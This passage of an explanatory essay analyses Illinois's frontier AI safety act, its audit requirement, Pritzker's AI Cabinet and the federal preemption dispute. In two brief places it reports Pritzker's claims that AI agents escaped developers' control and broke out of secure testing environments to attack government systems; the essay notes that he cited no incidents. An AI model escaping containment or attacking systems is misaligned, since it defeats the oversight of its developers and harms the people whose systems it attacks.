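Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that the act regulates, had supported it. Anthropic sent representatives to the signing, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* that the act would set a baseline for "every leading AI developer". OpenAI would have preferred a federal law, but Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a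 de facto national direction of travel". Both companies had their own reasons to favor the act, since they already had to prepare much the same documents for California and New York, and the act holds their large competitors to the same duties.

### Who can audit an AI company?

Trade groups objected mainly to the audit. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. Adam Kovacevich, head of Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, told WIRED that the bill was "all liability and no standards".

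After the bill passed, the trade association NetChoice sent Pritzker a letter, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), asking him to veto it or at least strike out the audit. The Computer & Communications Industry Association raised similar concerns in *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026). Pritzker signed the bill unchanged.

The critics are right that auditing frontier AI is not yet a settled profession. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where professional bodies have written detailed rules over decades. Nobody has written the equivalent for frontier AI. A Republican senator complained that an earlier draft would have let a next-door neighbor serve as the auditor. Legislators then added requirements on competence and independence, which rule out such an auditor but still leave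 a company considerable choice.

*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replied that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law itself will create demand for standards and expertise. This is plausible, because an auditing profession is unlikely to develop before anyone has to buy audits. But the first reports may be hard to compare, and the act does not explicitly require any agency to write a common method.

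The center also described the required audit as relatively modest, which answers much of Linero's objection. An auditor has to check whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its models are safe. If the framework promises three tests for help with biological weapons before every release, the auditor would check whether the company ran all three and acted on the results as promised. That still takes judgment, particularly about internal controls and what counts as "substantial" compliance, but it is closer to ordinary auditing than the critics suggested. Kovacevich's point about liability also seems overstated, since the penalty is for failing to arrange an audit, and a critical report costs the company money only if it reveals a violation.

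Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, sees the opposite problem. A company could write a plan, follow it and pass its audit, Wisor told Dougherty, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". In the example, the three tests might be too easy to reveal the danger, yet the auditor could still report full compliance. Wisor called the act "a huge step forward" but wants outside evaluators to assess the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release.

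Wisor's criticism is the more serious one. The act penalizes a company for breaking its promises, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. Publication partly counters this, because researchers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks and ask why one is weaker than another. But the outside evaluation Wisor wants would bring back Linero's objection in full, because evaluators would need an agreed standard for how much risk is too much.

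### The AI Cabinet

Pritzker signed Executive Order 2026-07 on 22 September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher publicly warned about AI. The order created the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Cabinet, an advisory group that cannot make rules. *Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation* (Carson, 2026) reports that its members are unpaid and will develop policy proposals through 2027. Pritzker said "Illinois won't wait" in a statement that also urged Congress and the White House to act.

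*Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a press release from Pritzker's office describing the cabinet's membership and tasks. Experts from universities, law, ethics and other fields will sit with senior officials from eight state agencies, including those responsible for emergency management, policing, public health, utilities and economic development. The list omits the Department of Human Rights, which enforces the law on AI in employment, and the attorney general, who enforces the new act but does not answer to Pritzker.

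The cabinet's first job is to prepare the state for AI-related incidents. It must write procedures for preventing and responding to them, learn from incidents elsewhere, and plan how to protect public buildings, water systems, schools and state computer networks. The act, by contrast, requires the state to collect reports from developers but does not set out what the state should do in an emergency.

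The cabinet must also assess whether several further measures are feasible. One is to make data center tax incentives, permits or operating approvals depend on safety and transparency standards. Pritzker had already paused new incentive agreements in June, so meeting those standards could become a condition for restarting them. The requirement would be awkward to apply because the company that owns a data center is often not the one that trains AI models there, and the state would have to decide whose safety record counts. The cabinet will also consider the burden data centers place on the grid.

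Illinois could also write AI safety standards into state purchasing and contracts. This may be the easiest option to adopt, since the state is the customer and Pritzker's agencies sign many of the contracts.

The most far-reaching option is strict liability for harm caused by AI. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless, only that its product caused the harm. This would go well beyond the new act, which gives injured people no right to sue, and it would make companies pay damages when risks their frameworks overlook cause harm. It would need legislation, and companies that accepted the audit might fight it. The order commits Pritzker only to having the idea studied.

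Jeff Keicher, a Republican state representative, cautiously welcomed the cabinet in *New Illinois 'AI Cabinet' could protect residents, rep says* (Reed, 2026). He was not sure that the recent warnings were justified, and wanted the group to weigh "safeguards and speed" together so that the state would protect individuals without holding back useful technology.

Pritzker's office promised to announce the members "in the coming weeks". As of early December, more than ten weeks later, no appointments or recommendations appear to be public.

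## Why does Pritzker oppose federal preemption while asking for federal rules?

Pritzker wants Congress to regulate AI developers, but he does not want a federal law to cancel what Illinois has already enacted. The two positions are compatible if federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed. The federal minimum wage, for example, is $7.25 an hour, and Illinois requires $15. Congress can also set a single standard and forbid states to add to it, as it did when it barred them from regulating airline fares. The Trump administration wants something closer to a single standard for AI.

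### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models or automated decision systems. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, expected the moratorium to block most AI laws in any state it applied to. It would probably have covered Illinois's law on AI in employment. The House text exempted laws with criminal penalties, so the state's ban on AI-generated abuse imagery would have survived.

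Senate Republicans turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving new broadband money because this kind of budget bill may contain only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and add exceptions, but Blackburn withdrew from the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates senators' opposition to preemption, since Cruz also voted for removal after the compromise collapsed.

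Attorney General Kwame Raoul and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general told Congress that the moratorium would remove state protections without putting workable federal rules in their place, according to Raoul's office. The coalition added that nobody could foresee every problem states would need to address over the following years. Raoul signed another letter later in 2025, when members of Congress tried again to bar state AI laws. State representative Abdelnasser Rashid also lobbied against preemption. Neither man answers to Pritzker, so their efforts are not evidence of his own view. Pritzker signed two more AI laws that August, on therapy and on community colleges, but legislators had passed both before the Senate vote.

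### How the December 2025 order works

Trump signed his order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs federal agencies to act against state laws until Congress passes such a standard.

The attorney general had 30 days to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. The task force cannot block a law itself, so it has to persuade a federal judge to do so.

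The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those the task force should consider. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order criticizes a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says could push models toward false results. That criticism could also apply to the Illinois employment law, which also bans discriminatory effects, though it regulates how employers use software rather than what the software produces. The act on frontier models, which Pritzker signed seven months later, requires a good deal of disclosure, so it could be challenged on First Amendment grounds.

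The order also threatens states' federal funding. The Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, or BEAD, is a $42 billion federal program that mainly pays for internet connections in places with poor service. States with laws on the list were to lose their "non-deployment funds", the money left after a state pays to build the connections. Agencies also had to consider whether they could attach conditions to other grants, under which a state with an existing offending law might have to promise not to enforce it while it received the money.

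Two further instructions would use agencies to preempt state laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. Both agencies would need to show that Congress gave them this power, which looks difficult for the FCC because it mainly regulates communications networks.

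Finally, the order told two White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft could not preempt state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or rules on states' own purchase and use of AI. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that state laws protecting children from online predators would remain in effect. But these exceptions apply only to the draft legislation, not to the parts of the order on lawsuits and funding.

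### "Totally unreasonable" and "unlawful"

At the signing, Trump said AI companies should be able to get approval from one source without going to "various other places like Illinois with Pritzker, who's a totally unreasonable person" (The Center Square, *Trump outlines AI order, calls Pritzker 'totally unreasonable'*, 2025). No Illinois AI law at the time required developers to get the state's approval for a model. Trump may have been thinking of data centers, which do need local permits, but the order mostly protected state rules on those.

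A spokesperson for Pritzker's office called the order "unlawful" and "a blatant federal overreach", according to IPM Newsroom's *Illinois leaders 'won't back down' following Trump's order limiting AI regulation*. The office described the threat to broadband money as "reckless" and said it "doesn't protect anyone but the wealthy". It was still reviewing the order and deciding what to do next.

Calling the whole order "unlawful" is too sweeping. A president may tell the Justice Department to sue states and ask Congress for a law, and the order instructs agencies to stay within existing law. The funding threat is most open to challenge, because Congress decides the conditions on federal grants. State representative Daniel Didech made this narrower case in a statement published in full in *Illinois legislator vows that state 'won't be bullied' by Trump executive order* (Miller, 2025). He objected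 that the administration was threatening "statutorily guaranteed federal funds", but conceded that Congress should handle many aspects of AI regulation.

### Is there a patchwork of state laws?

Sacks said at the signing that states had passed more than a hundred AI laws, a quarter of them in Illinois, California and New York. He complained of "50 states running in 50 different directions". His count was about right, since 38 states had adopted around 100 measures in 2025. States have since enacted 280 of the 1,539 AI bills introduced in 2026, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures quoted in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026).

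The number of state AI laws does not show how often they conflict. A company can comply with one state's law on abuse imagery and another state's law on political advertisements without trouble. The frontier-model laws in Illinois, California and New York are largely the same.

The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on particular uses. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told Capitol News Illinois that conflicting rules on chatbots, education and therapy were part of the problem. For example, a company whose mental health chatbot is legal in Utah has to block users in Illinois. This burdens companies, especially small ones, but Americans accept the same kind of burden in medicine, insurance and law, where each state issues its own licenses.

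### The interstate commerce argument

Sacks also suggested that the federal government can override state AI laws because it has power over interstate commerce. The Constitution gives that power to Congress, so it is a much stronger basis for a federal statute than for an executive order. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, agreed with Pritzker's office on this question. Days before the signing, he said, "An executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action".

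The Justice Department can also use the Commerce Clause where Congress has passed no law, because courts have long held that the clause still limits the states, mainly to stop them from favoring local businesses over outsiders. The order claims that some state AI laws break this rule by regulating beyond their states' borders.

John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, responded by citing a 2023 Supreme Court decision on pork. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa had to change their barns or give up a large market. The Court upheld the law, rejecting the producers' argument that a state law is invalid simply because it controls what businesses do in other states.

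The Illinois act on frontier models resembles the pork law. It covers a company in San Francisco on the same terms as one in Chicago, and it affects how companies work everywhere because they sell one product nationwide. The pork ruling therefore helps Illinois considerably, but most of the justices still accepted that a court can strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. The Justice Department could argue that yearly audits are such a burden, but it seems unlikely to convince a judge that their cost to a few very large companies clearly exceeds the value of preventing mass casualties.

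### The order's first year

The White House made the legislative request in a four-page framework on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to broadly preempt state AI laws, create no new AI regulator and protect AI companies from "open-ended liability", according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026). It also asked for measures on children, energy costs and copyright.

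Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reported that the framework would let states keep enforcing laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers. States could also keep their zoning rules and decide how their own agencies use AI. Under those exceptions, Illinois would keep its ban on AI-generated abuse imagery and probably its rule on community college instructors. It could argue that its therapy law protects consumers. Its act on frontier models would be harder to keep, since the framework would also keep states out of areas "better suited to the federal government". The strict liability that Pritzker's AI Cabinet is studying would directly conflict with the framework.

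According to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026), Trump's AI framework would have been hard to get through Congress even under Republican control, because disagreements over AI cut across party lines. The framework was not attached to any bill.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a separate bipartisan proposal, the Great American AI Act. The draft would not override the Illinois act or similar laws elsewhere, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and would sacrifice other state laws on children, civil rights and consumers. By November, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. It had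 regulated one narrow subject, in 2025, by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

The order did not deter Illinois. The employment law took effect on schedule. Pluribus News reported that legislators passed the act on frontier models in May 2026 despite the administration's warning that states should wait for a national framework. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found other states doing the same six months after the order.

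In September Trump tried a voluntary approach. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined a White House accord that calls on companies to monitor their models' capabilities, hire independent auditors and have a committee of directors oversee the results. WTTW News' *With New Democratic Congress Incoming, Pritzker Calls for Federal AI Regulations* (2026) describes the accord as a nonbinding pledge. In the accord, the White House endorsed independent audits, the part of the Illinois act that trade groups had fought hardest. Unlike the act, the accord has no penalty for a company that skips its audit.

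The Justice Department set up another AI task force in November. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported that it will coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI. The separate AI Litigation Task Force exists solely to challenge state laws.

### The September interview

Pritzker's statements on AI risk became much stronger in September 2026, after warnings from inside the AI companies drew wide public attention. When he signed the act in July, he said that "Illinois has chosen our path", according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. On 20 September he told ABC's Jonathan Karl that "You can't do this state by state" and called for both a national and an international effort.

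In an ABC News interview, *Gov. Pritzker* (2026), Pritzker described AI as "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons" and urged Congress to make regulation a top priority. He believed Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax", was letting the industry regulate itself even after AI systems had escaped their developers' control.

Pritzker rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He said a ban was "not going to happen" because the world already has AI. He was arguing that a ban would fail, which leaves open whether he would want one that worked. The argument is also weak, because governments could still prohibit something more powerful than existing AI. Nuclear weapons had existed for more than twenty years when governments agreed to limit their spread.

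### The September essay

That agreement is the starting point of *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* (Pritzker, 2026), an essay published ten days later in The Contrarian, an online outlet critical of Trump. Pritzker recalled President Lyndon Johnson signing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968. He wrote that the rival United States and Soviet Union negotiated because both feared destruction, and that leaders should now do the same over AI. He criticized Trump for missing a chance to raise the subject when Chinese President Xi Jinping visited the White House that month.

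The comparison is more useful as an argument for talking to China than as a guide to what an agreement would contain. The 1968 treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while other members gave up the right to acquire them, and inspectors could check compliance by tracking uranium and plutonium. Pritzker did not say which countries or companies should accept limits on AI, or how anyone would check compliance.

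His evidence for the danger comes mostly from people in the industry. "I'm not an AI expert," he wrote, but he thought officials should listen when developers give up fortunes to issue warnings. That is a reasonable way for a governor to judge a technical question, since people rarely give up that much money to mislead others. He also said that AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of "secure testing environments" and attacked government systems online, but he did not name the incidents.

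The essay calls on federal leaders to adopt an AI response plan that "begins with the baseline" of the Illinois act, requires transparency and creates checks and balances. It also calls for them to negotiate with allies and adversaries over existential risks, and for public officials in both parties to reject political spending by AI and technology companies.

The domestic rules Pritzker proposes are weak for the danger he describes. If AI threatens humanity as nuclear weapons do, a yearly check on whether companies follow plans they wrote themselves is a light safeguard. He partly acknowledged this by calling the act a "bare minimum" and promising that Illinois would go further, but he named no stricter federal rule, such as requiring models to pass a test before release.

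### The November agenda

On 4 November, the day after his reelection, Pritzker published about 200 proposals for the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority. He had asked his deputies and state agencies to identify federal decisions that were harming Illinois and propose what Congress should do about them. The State of Illinois Newsroom's *Gov. Pritzker Releases "Fighting for Illinois"* (2026) lists "AI guardrails" among the calls he was renewing, along with a higher minimum wage and an end to the war in Iran. His own remarks in the release focused on wages, costs and corruption.

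The agenda's section on digital policy asks Congress to pass lasting privacy laws, require companies to assess, test and monitor the risks of AI, and make data centers use energy and water efficiently, according to WTTW News. The request on AI risks may go further than the Illinois act, which requires large developers to describe their risk assessments but lets them choose the tests.

The agenda calls for federal action that builds on what Illinois and other states have done rather than overriding it. If Congress required an independent audit every two years, for example, Illinois could keep requiring one every year under the agenda, whereas a single national standard would end the yearly audit.

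Pritzker's other statements are more ambiguous. "You can't do this state by state" could be an argument for a single standard. In his essay, he used "baseline" to mean what a federal plan should contain at the start, and did not say whether states could add to it. The agenda, as reported, protects existing state laws but is less clear about future ones. Overall, his statements suggest that he wants a federal minimum, and he has not publicly offered to give up any Illinois law in return for a national one. The act he signed is slightly more flexible, because it lets developers follow federal rules instead if those rules include equally strict audits.

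Didech, who sponsored that act in the House, seems more willing to accept a single standard. He told Capitol News Illinois in November that strong federal rules on catastrophic risk would be preferable to 50 different state laws, and that states had acted because Washington had not. A single federal standard is probably better for frontier models if it is as strict as the state laws, since a second audit of the same company would add little. Pritzker's position is easier to defend for therapy or hiring, where states have long made their own rules. It would also keep state laws in force if federal enforcement proved weak. But a federal minimum that states could exceed would not give companies the uniformity they want, and Trump, who can veto any bill until January 2029, has asked for a federal standard that overrides state laws.

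### Is he running for president?

Pritzker's stance on AI could also help him in a 2028 presidential campaign. He made his strongest statements on national television and in a national outlet, and attacked Trump in both. The interview came less than seven weeks before the midterm elections, while he was supporting Democratic candidates around the country. He published 200 proposals for Congress on the first morning after winning a third term, and Northern Public Radio highlighted the timing in its headline (*On 1st day since winning 3rd term as governor*, 2026). He would have had less reason to publish them that morning if he had no interest in higher office.

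Other evidence suggests ambition is at most part of the explanation. Pritzker signed his first AI law in 2019, when the subject won few votes, and the act of July 2026 came before public concern surged in September. He also rejected the superintelligence ban, which might have appealed to Sanders's supporters in a Democratic primary. Apart from any campaign, a governor has reason to address Congress when the federal government threatens his state's laws. A possible campaign explains the timing and the national audience better than his opposition to preemption, which DeSantis and many Republican attorneys general shared.
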